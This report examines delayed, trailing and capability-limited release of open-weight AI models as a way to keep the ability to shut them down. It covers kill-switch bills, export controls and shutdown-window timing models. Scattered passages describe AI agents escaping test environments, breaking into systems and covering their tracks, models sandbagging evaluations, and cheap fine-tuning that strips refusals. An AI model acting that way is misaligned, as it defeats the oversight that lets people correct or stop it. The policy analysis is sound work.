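# Delayed and threshold-gated release of open-weight AI models as a way to keep the ability to shut them down

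## Why published weights cannot be switched off, and what release rules try to keep

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Once other people hold copies, neither the developer nor a government can switch the model off everywhere. Some researchers and developers have therefore proposed delaying the release of weights, or releasing them only when a model falls below a capability threshold, so that each new dangerous capability first appears in a model that someone can still shut down.

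### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialized chips on which AI runs), while a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone who downloads them therefore gets the full result of training without having to repeat it.

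"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still treats the weights as the most important part for control. Anyone who has them can retrain the model for another purpose, and a license that forbids this is hard to enforce.

The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or an API, an interface through which other software calls the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor use, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but the developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy.

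*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and published models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August, had had the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file, but nobody would have had to use it. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

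Account bans also stop working, because nobody needs an account to run a model on their own computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used such bans in 2026 when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, and it also reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone running the weights privately can also leave out the filters that hosted services use to screen requests and replies. The refusals trained into the model itself take a little more work to remove. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, cites research in CTC Sentinel (2026) in which further training on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about one percent. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists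 more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated", slang for a model stripped of its refusals.

Publishing weights still lets users keep their data on their own systems, adapt a model to a neglected language, audit it independently and avoid depending on a handful of companies. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. That month, Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents after the safeguards on closed models blocked its analysis as a suspected attack. Rules that delay or limit publication are meant to keep benefits like these while preserving the ability to stop a dangerous model.

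### How a hosted model comes to a halt

In this report, halt capacity means the ability of a developer or government to stop every running copy of a model quickly. For a hosted model, this involves noticing a problem, deciding to act, stopping the servers and checking that they have stopped.

When a developer hosts a model, it is usually best placed to notice problems because it has logs of requests and, for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), records of what they did. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem first, as with GPT-4o, but they can report it to a company that can investigate.

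Perez (2026), a law professor, writes in *The Law of Stop* that any scheme for stopping a machine must settle what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. A developer may withdraw its own model at any time, but a government's authority is more limited. Perez finds that no American legal instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an export-control measure.

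The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026 and that is not law, would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the company to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), end user access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The Secretary could also order milder measures, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services back to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights and usage records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this by audit or on-site inspection.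 A petition against the order would not suspend it.

Each of these measures works through servers and accounts that the company controls. When the company ends the processes that hold the weights in memory, the model stops responding to everyone. Agents offer another place to intervene. Perez points out that a model only outputs requests, and that a separate program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, carries them out. Revoking the keys stops the agent, whatever the model outputs next.

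Hosted access makes it possible to stop a model, but doesn't make it likely that anyone will. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. The database covers deepfakes and vehicles as well as chatbots, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the most capable models are stopped. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach and interrupt those components without causing a worse hazard. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers helps mostly by keeping those components within reach.

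### What fails once others hold copies

If the dangerous behavior appears in a model whose weights are public, the developer may not find out until it has caused damage, because the developer has no logs from other people's machines. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to establish even how far an open model has spread, and that common modifications can make today's watermarks, the hidden marks meant to identify a model's output, undetectable.

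A shutdown order needs someone to receive it. The Kill Switch bill would apply to companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial operation, so it would not cover a small firm or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy. The Secretary could revise these definitions every year, considering how developers make weights available, but a wider definition would not identify who has a copy of the weights.

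The developer can still take down its own hosted version and the download page, but every other copy keeps running. An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what an emergency shutdown would then require. Authorities would first have to find the hardware, for instance by tracing internet addresses. Barnett and colleagues expect this to be anywhere from manageable to effectively impossible, depending on whether the system runs in a few data centers or on many personal computers. Authorities would then try to limit further spread through identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down a system confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward", but they do not know whether it is feasible at all to shut down one that has spread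 widely across other machines. The last resorts they list for further research include cutting parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons.

The appendix is a first list of ideas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI development, and nobody has tried the measures on a real case. The paper's ratings of technical readiness are more useful for release decisions. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as ready now, with no technological hurdle. They give their lowest rating to tools that might control a model after publication, such as weights that run only on particular hardware or that resist retraining. By these ratings, it is easiest to act before the weights are published.

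There is also no known way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. He gives the same rating to training one, because training spreads copies across many chips and a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. Theft is a further weakness, because a hosted model can be shut down only while its weights stay secret. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer whose weights leak, like one that publishes them, cannot decommission what others build on them.

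*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments keep some control after release, because running an open model at scale still takes specialized chips that most people can't afford. Most of these chips are in centralized clusters, so governments can act on the clusters' owners. Hadley considers this protection thin. Someone with hardware at home can't run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, he writes, but the barrier is logistical and falls as soon as one host in a permissive country offers the stripped model to anyone with an account. An order to the large cloud companies would probably remove most of the running copies of a very large open model, but not those on small private clusters. How much that matters depends on whether the danger needs thousands of copies or one.

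### The shutdown window and the three kinds of rule

If a developer can halt a model before publishing its weights but probably not afterwards, the time before publication is valuable. The shutdown window is the time between a capability's first use in a model that its developer can halt and its first appearance in published weights. If an open-weight model is the first to have the capability, the window is zero. Without a release rule, the window is roughly how far open models lag behind closed ones, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) put at less than a year.

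There are three kinds of proposed rule for protecting the window. A fixed-delay rule allows publication only after a set time has passed since the model was completed or launched as a hosted service. A trailing rule allows publication only if the model is weaker than the best closed model or, in a stricter version, the best open one. A capability-limit rule allows publication only if the model stays below a fixed level of dangerous capability, whatever other models can do.

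A hypothetical example shows how much they differ. A developer launches a model called Heron as a hosted service on March 1 and wants to publish its weights. Heron scores 50 on a test of hacking skill, compared with 60 for the best closed model and 40 for the best open model. A closed model first reached 50 on October 1, five months before Heron's launch.

| Rule | Comparison | When Heron's weights may go out | Shutdown window for a score of 50 |
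|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 12 months | Date of hosted launch | March 1 of the next year | 17 months |
| Trailing the best closed model | 50 against 60 | At once | 5 months |
| Trailing the best open model | 50 against 40 | When another open model scores above 50 | Ends when another developer publishes |
| Capability limit of 45 | 50 against 45 | Never, unless someone raises the limit | Heron never ends it |

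The windows in the table hold only if no other developer publishes a model that scores 50 in the meantime. The first such release ends the window for everyone, even if other developers withhold their weights.

With a fixed delay, everyone knows the release date in advance, but harmless and dangerous models wait equally long. A rule that trails the best closed model moves with the frontier, so if closed models reach a score of 90, a developer may publish a model that scores 85. If every developer followed a rule that trails the best open model, open models would stay at 40. A capability limit doesn't change as other models improve, so in theory it best protects the period in which models can still be shut down, but it also puts the developer at the greatest disadvantage when competitors ignore it.

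### Misuse and loss of control

A delay might guard against two harms, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses the model for a harmful end, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In loss of control, the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The Kill Switch bill's examples of loss of control include a model that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a shutdown mechanism or obtains its own weights without authorization.

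A period of hosted access before release helps against both misuse and loss of control. It keeps filters and account bans in place while defenders prepare for misuse. Once the weights are out, a malicious user needs only one copy. Hosted access also gives people time to see what the model does on its own while they can still stop every copy. A hosted model that tried to spread would first have to steal its weights, whereas an open one could download them.

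A developer can test before launch whether a model gives competent help with a pathogen, but an unintended goal may appear only during long use. Perez also cites experiments in which models deliberately did poorly on evaluations when doing well would have kept them from being deployed.

Most release policies and proposals were written with misuse in mind. Özcan and colleagues would restrict access where there are credible threats of misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts the risks of publication by the kind of person who might exploit the weights. The U.S. government's voluntary testing agreements with the large laboratories, as Hadley describes them, cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hadley complains that research has the opposite imbalance, with philanthropic money going mostly to scenarios in which a system escapes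 human control. That money has had little visible effect on the rules for publishing weights. A capability limit on knowledge of pathogens would let through a model that resists shutdown if its knowledge of pathogens was below the limit. A twelve-month delay would catch the same model only if somebody noticed the resistance in that time.

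## The rules that have been proposed

Researchers, think tanks and a U.S. government agency have all proposed rules for publishing model weights. Most would tie publication to a safety test or to the state of society's defenses, and few set a waiting period. The proposals mainly address misuse and competition, so if a rule preserves the ability to shut models down, that tends to be a side effect.

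*Thoughts on open source AI*, a 2023 post on an online forum for AI safety research, takes its rule from software security. In 2024 NTIA, the U.S. Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published recommendations on open weights. Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary* for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a trade to American laboratories in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

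| Proposal | When weights may go out | Who judges | If the model fails | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thoughts on open source AI* | Once society can withstand the harms the model would enable | Left open | The developer waits, with no time limit | Preventing catastrophes from open models |
| NTIA | By default, unless a risk crosses a threshold | U.S. government | Hosted access only, or no release | Responding quickly to specific risks |
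| Özcan and colleagues | When evidence shows that the risks can be mitigated | Safety institutes set thresholds | Access for verified researchers only | Preventing misuse |
| Manhattan Institute | On a regular schedule, after a risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | The weights stay private | Competing with Chinese open models |

### Capability limits

Özcan and colleagues want a common standard because one company can publish a model similar to one that another considers too dangerous to publish. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests, so the example is better evidence of uneven standards than of equal danger.

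Under the plan proposed by Özcan and colleagues, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would develop risk thresholds and test methods. Developers would keep publishing most models. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was useful to science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, an environment where they work with the model without holding its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share even in these ways, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

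Sandboxes and verified downloads have been proposed as protection against leaks and misuse. A sandbox also preserves the ability to shut a model down, because its operator can close the sandbox. Verified downloads would leave copies on other people's machines, but an authority would at least have a list of people to contact.

NTIA came closer to the idea of a shutdown window. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it, and advised the government to track this period because restrictions work best before an open model has the capability. NTIA wanted the time for making policy, but one policy it listed, letting the public use a model only as a hosted service, would also keep the ability to shut the model down.

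NTIA's method starts from a list of specific risks. For each risk, the government would choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. Audits of closed models would supply some of the indicators, since what closed models can do now is a good guide to what open models will do later. The responses range from better filters against fraudulent email and controls on physical materials to licensing before release and a complete ban on distribution. NTIA would restrict weights only if the marginal risks (those the release adds to what is already available) substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

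Limits on AI models can quickly become outdated. Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined the models of concern partly by size, in tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. American free-speech law is another obstacle. NTIA expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on what a model does, such as a demonstrated ability to evade human control, than to one based on expression. If that is right, a U.S. rule aimed at loss of control could be easier to defend in court than one aimed at dangerous information.

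Little came of the plan. NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Some of the evidence was to come from safety-test results that developers reported under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes instead requiring laboratories to publish small "analog" models, lists the order among several safety measures defeated by criticism that they would hinder innovation. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an order in 2026 establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Reviews of closed models could still provide the early warning NTIA wanted if the reviewers shared their findings with whoever decides on open releases.

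### Waiting for defenses

Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually tell the affected company, give it a set time to fix the flaw, and then publish the details. Google gave users of SHA-1, a common function for verifying data, 90 days to stop using it before publishing its method of attack.

*Thoughts on open source AI* proposes treating a new model's dangerous capabilities like a software security flaw. Before publication, testers would look for serious harms that the model would newly make possible and report them so that others could build defenses. The testers would need everything that later users would have, including the means to retrain the model and to combine it with the best hosted one. If the model could write expert phishing messages (which trick people into revealing passwords) to huge numbers of people, the public would need a free tool that reliably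 detected them. If it could guide a layperson to a new pathogen, governments might have to make DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders or close those that don't.

The author drops the deadline, though, which is the part of the security practice that pushes companies to act. A developer could not announce that it would publish in 90 days whether or not the defenses were ready, because some defenses might take a decade. The wait would depend on the danger. The author thinks Llama 2 could have been released immediately, while a model with a catastrophic ability that nobody can defend against would stay private forever. Without a deadline, others would have little reason to hurry, so the author suggests that governments fine companies that neglect their part of the work.

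One commenter replied that this would amount to a ban, because no tester could rule out every new harm, small developers couldn't afford to try, and nobody would have an incentive to certify that the defenses were ready. The author, who endorsed the argument only about 50 percent, conceded that it would work as a ban if dangerous capabilities arrived faster than the defenses, but said that if they came slowly, developers would only have to run the tests.

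Any rule that checks a model only once has another problem. A model that is harmless with today's tools might become dangerous a few months after it is published, when someone combines it with a newer hosted model or retrains it with a better method. By then its developer could no longer restrict access.

The plan also relies on a trustworthy hosted model to watch for attacks. The author assumes such a model exists, and advises readers who are more worried about misaligned closed systems to concentrate on those instead. If the hosted model itself had to be shut down, the defenses would be lost too.

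Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds a period of hosted access before publication. The laboratory, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, regards publication as irreversible and would first test the model, help defenders and release in stages. According to SmarterX, the stages run from monitored APIs to full publication, and access widens only when the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines presents this as a way to reduce misuse, but it would also let the laboratory observe the model's behavior while shutdown is still possible. The length of this period would depend on the laboratory's own reading of the evidence.

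### Scheduled releases behind the frontier

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In their Manhattan Institute proposal, Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. They argue that software developers build on Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and unpredictable.

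The published models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the intellectual property of existing firms. Gupta and colleagues admit that few models may fit. The requirement to beat the alternatives is a problem for the shutdown window. If it means outperforming them, each release becomes the best open model in the world, and nobody can withdraw whatever new capability it brings. A rule that keeps releases behind the best open model does the opposite. Releases that beat the Chinese models would still trail the best closed models, so there would be a window, but its length would depend on the schedule and on what the evaluators tested for.

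Current and former antitrust officials have also questioned whether the laboratories need the antitrust exemption they would get in return for accepting regulation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. But the existing guidance concerns technical information about cyber threats and may not cover agreements on release timing. An agreement among competitors to delay their open models would therefore carry more legal risk than an exchange of warnings about hackers.

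Developers already commonly kept their open models behind the closed frontier without any agreement requiring it. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) observed that OpenAI had approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, and that Meta was holding back its largest open model. The commentary treats this as a mistake that other developers and legislators should not copy.

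### The case against holding open models back

The largest statement of the opposing view is the industry letter of July 24, 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although most of their models are closed, and that Anthropic did not. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They object to prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

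They also argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and closed services may refuse to help them. Hugging Face ran into this in July, before it finished its investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. That case supports having good open models, but not necessarily publishing the newest capabilities immediately. Gupta and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese open models still trail closed ones on hacking tasks, so Hugging Face could probably still have used GLM-5.2 under a rule that let trailing models through. A long fixed delay might have prevented that.

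The signatories also warn that a few closed providers create "single points of failure". AI Frontiers calls the result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on a handful of companies for technology that they can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025, people had shared about 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A fixed delay would postpone such work, whereas a permanent trailing rule would always leave users of open models with weaker ones than closed providers offer. The concentration that worries the signatories also makes a shutdown possible, because a service's only provider can turn it off.

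Rules that favor hosted models would also favor the companies that sell them. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including Trump's adviser David Sacks warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalizing open models would let other countries take the lead in them. These are good reasons to keep closed-model companies from setting the limits alone, but they are weaker objections to limits that an independent body sets after testing both open and closed models.

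The AI Frontiers commentary would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that a versatile technology should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict it only on good evidence of a danger they can't reduce with fewer drawbacks. It describes bills in Congress that would allow open release only of "frontier models with low risk" and would make it a crime to upload or even download others. The commentary accepts independent testing before release, sharing the findings with government institutes and a written release decision. It still disagrees with *Thoughts on open source AI* about what to do when the tests are inconclusive, since it would publish the model and *Thoughts on open source AI* favors waiting.

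Part of that case depends on the evidence of August 2025, when AI Frontiers judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages and noted that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. A year later, MacCarthy cited an agent running on Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then cover its tracks. He also cited Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation.

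### Anthropic's position

Three days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a reply in the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had heard accusations that the company wanted to ban open weights to protect its business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority with more powerful models, whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

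His second fear is that models will be misused for cyber or biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier in these respects because their developers lose control of them. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He writes that whether publishing weights adds danger should "emerge from testing".

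Amodei's proposal also tests for alignment, so it is broader than rules that test only for misuse and might catch a model that resists control. He does not say what should happen when a model fails or who would enforce it, and these questions matter most for open models.

He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while preparing vaccines and other protection takes years even in the best case. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time would favor the attackers, and a release delay would have to last long enough for defenders to prepare. A few months would be enough to fix some software but not to prepare a vaccine.

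The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* replies that the most instructive incident of the summer, OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, "did not involve open weights at all". It also objects that Anthropic, which sells to the U.S. government, presents a preference about which states hold powerful AI as a safety argument. The incident does show that hosting a model doesn't make it safe. Amodei's proposal to test closed models too answers some of the criticism, but not the charge of self-interest.

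### Who would be bound

American law now applies more easily to closed models than to open ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the federal review should cover both. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the open version skips the review, it will get less scrutiny than the closed one, even though it can't be recalled after release.

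Two bills in Congress would give the government emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers can't do this to copies that others have downloaded, so the bill, read literally, would forbid publishing the weights of any model it covers. But its definition of a covered company is narrow and may exempt a developer that gives its weights away.

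Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week. It would make large developers publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. Such an order would do little against an open model unless it came before publication. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would not cover a smaller model that better training methods had made just as dangerous, much as a limit on size would have missed the small version of Llama 3.

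Critics of the bill still worried that regulators might use it against open source. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in reply that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks.

Export controls have already stopped two hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, according to The Next Web. The order took effect worldwide because Anthropic controlled every authorized copy.

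A similar order against a published model would have no such effect. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models and excluded published ones, as *The open-weight paradox* describes. According to Just Security, extending controls to open weights would require developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right choke points.

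The companies that store or run the models are the obvious ones to regulate. MacCarthy would ban models that fail their safety assessments, and he expects a U.S. ban to reach Hugging Face and the large cloud providers. He compares it to gun laws, which improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, but it also argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Controls on hosts could limit widespread misuse but would miss copies on private hardware.

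American rules would also miss many important developers. Gupta and colleagues cite figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent. If only American laboratories delayed their releases, the release of a Chinese model could still end the shutdown window for a given capability. Washington has considered putting pressure on the users and hosts of Chinese models. According to Lawfare, there has been talk of making companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table".

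Distillation makes the problem worse, because rivals can train on a hosted model's outputs before its developer releases the weights. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, whose weights are public. A long hosted period therefore doesn't guarantee a long wait before a matching open model appears. Amodei has called for stopping industrial-scale distillation and restricting chip sales to China. He argues for these measures on national security grounds, but if they worked, they would also slow the arrival of matching open models.

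MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that testing has to extend to China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules before it could enter the U.S. market, and regards the exemption for open models as giving up leverage. That requirement would put more pressure on developers that sell hosted access to Americans than on a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

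## When a delay leaves time for a shutdown: the argument and its models

How long a developer should keep weights private depends on how quickly people can notice a dangerous capability and stop the model, and on how soon someone else publishes weights with the same capability. Researchers have formally modeled release timing, mainly to study attackers and defenders competing to use a new AI system. Their calculations don't include a shutdown, but parts of them apply to it.

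### The timing condition

Suppose a developer starts running a model with a new dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The developer hosts the model and plans to publish the weights after a delay. The shutdown window then has this length:

window = the shorter of the developer's delay and the time until someone else's equivalent release

The delay is long enough only if the whole response fits inside the window:

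detection time + decision time + shutdown time ≤ window

Suppose a developer delays release by 26 weeks, but a rival publishes an equivalent model in week 17. People need 10 weeks to detect the problem, 4 to decide, and 1 to stop the servers and check that they have stopped. The rival's release shortens the window to 17 weeks, and the response takes 15, which leaves 2 weeks. The table changes these assumed values one at a time.

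| Case | Delay | Rival's release | Response | Window | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 26 weeks | Week 17 | 15 weeks | 17 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Developer doubles the delay | 52 weeks | Week 17 | 15 weeks | 17 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Detection takes half as long | 26 weeks | Week 17 | 10 weeks | 17 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Rival publishes sooner | 26 weeks | Week 12 | 15 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 weeks too late |
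| No rival publishes | 26 weeks | None | 15 weeks | 26 weeks | 11 weeks |

Doubling the delay gains nothing, because the rival still publishes in week 17. A developer acting alone can lengthen the window only up to the date of the next equivalent release, which it doesn't know when it chooses the delay. Faster detection helps in every case.

Stopping the first model doesn't stop the rival's, so the two spare weeks are all the time left to persuade or order the rival to keep its weights private. If the rival publishes anyway, the shutdown will have been complete for only two weeks.

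Outsiders may have less time to respond than the developer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) predicts that the developers with the most computing power will discover dangerous capabilities first. It argues that society's protective measures depend on the time between those developers disclosing a capability and malicious or irresponsible users gaining it. If the developer in the example used the model privately for eight weeks before telling anyone, a government would have nine weeks, less than the response takes.

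*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that controls on computing power may influence when a capability spreads, to whom and for what purpose, more than whether it spreads at all, so people have to use the extra time to prepare. Likewise, if nobody looks for problems during the 26 weeks of a release delay, or nobody has the authority to act on them, the delay only postpones the loss of control over the copies.

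### Where each rule falls short

Of the three kinds of rule, only a fixed delay guarantees a set length of time before release, and only for developers who follow it. When the delay ends and the weights are released, those developers permanently lose the ability to shut down that generation of models, even if a fault surfaces later. By then they may be hosting a stronger model that they can still shut down.

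How often that happens depends on how often the fault appears. If it appears on average once in a year of ordinary use and is equally likely to appear in any week, a 26-week delay would catch it about 39 percent of the time and a 52-week delay about 63 percent. Catching it 95 percent of the time would take a delay of about three years. These figures cover only noticing the fault. If people need five more weeks to decide and act, the fault has to appear by week 21 of a 26-week delay, and the chance of acting in time falls to 33 percent.

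Wider use of the hosted model probably reveals faults sooner, which is a reason to offer hosted access widely during the delay instead of keeping the model inside the company.

A trailing rule guarantees that a stronger closed model exists, but not that anyone has observed the capability for any length of time. Suppose no model has scored above 50 until a closed model scoring 60 launches on Monday. The rule lets the developer of an open model scoring 59 publish it on Tuesday, which leaves a window of one day for that score.

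The rule permits publication even when an open model trails closed ones by only a day. Open models have usually trailed by months, but in those cases the lag is what protects people. A government could fix the rule by requiring that some closed model reached the candidate's score at least 26 weeks earlier. That would add a fixed delay to the trailing rule and would bring the problem of rivals who don't comply.

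A single overall score can also hide a lead in one skill. The open candidate might trail the closed model 59 to 60 overall but lead it 45 to 40 on hacking. If no other model had reached 45 on hacking, the window for that level of hacking would be zero, so a trailing rule has to compare each dangerous capability separately.

A capability limit does not set a release date, so a model just below it can be released the day it is finished. If the limit on hacking is 45, a model that scores 44 gets no period of observation, even if no earlier model scored above 30. The limit therefore has to be set at the right level from the start, and the right level may change.

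In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the threshold depends partly on societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model that is too dangerous to publish in a society with weak defenses can therefore be acceptable in one with stronger defenses. According to the framework, publishing weights can build resilience, but this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

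For the limit to keep up with society's defenses, someone has to review it and raise it as those defenses improve. Each increase sets the release date of the models it newly allows, but nobody can say in advance when that will be. Özcan and colleagues describe the present as a narrow window in which societies can still prepare deliberately because the threats from open models remain comparatively limited. A limit set in this period will probably need early review.

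Theft and distillation shorten the window under every rule. Theft can end it unannounced, possibly without the developer knowing. If someone steals the weights in week 9 of the example, the 15-week response comes six weeks too late to reach every copy. If the thief keeps the weights secret, the public still can't get them, but a shutdown would miss the copy that probably matters most.

Distillation works more slowly, by bringing forward the rival's release. Offering the hosted model more widely helps people find faults, but it also makes it easier for the rival to collect answers to train on. The developer could limit distillation by capping requests and watching for bulk collection, though this would somewhat reduce the number of ordinary users who might notice something wrong.

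### A six-month lead

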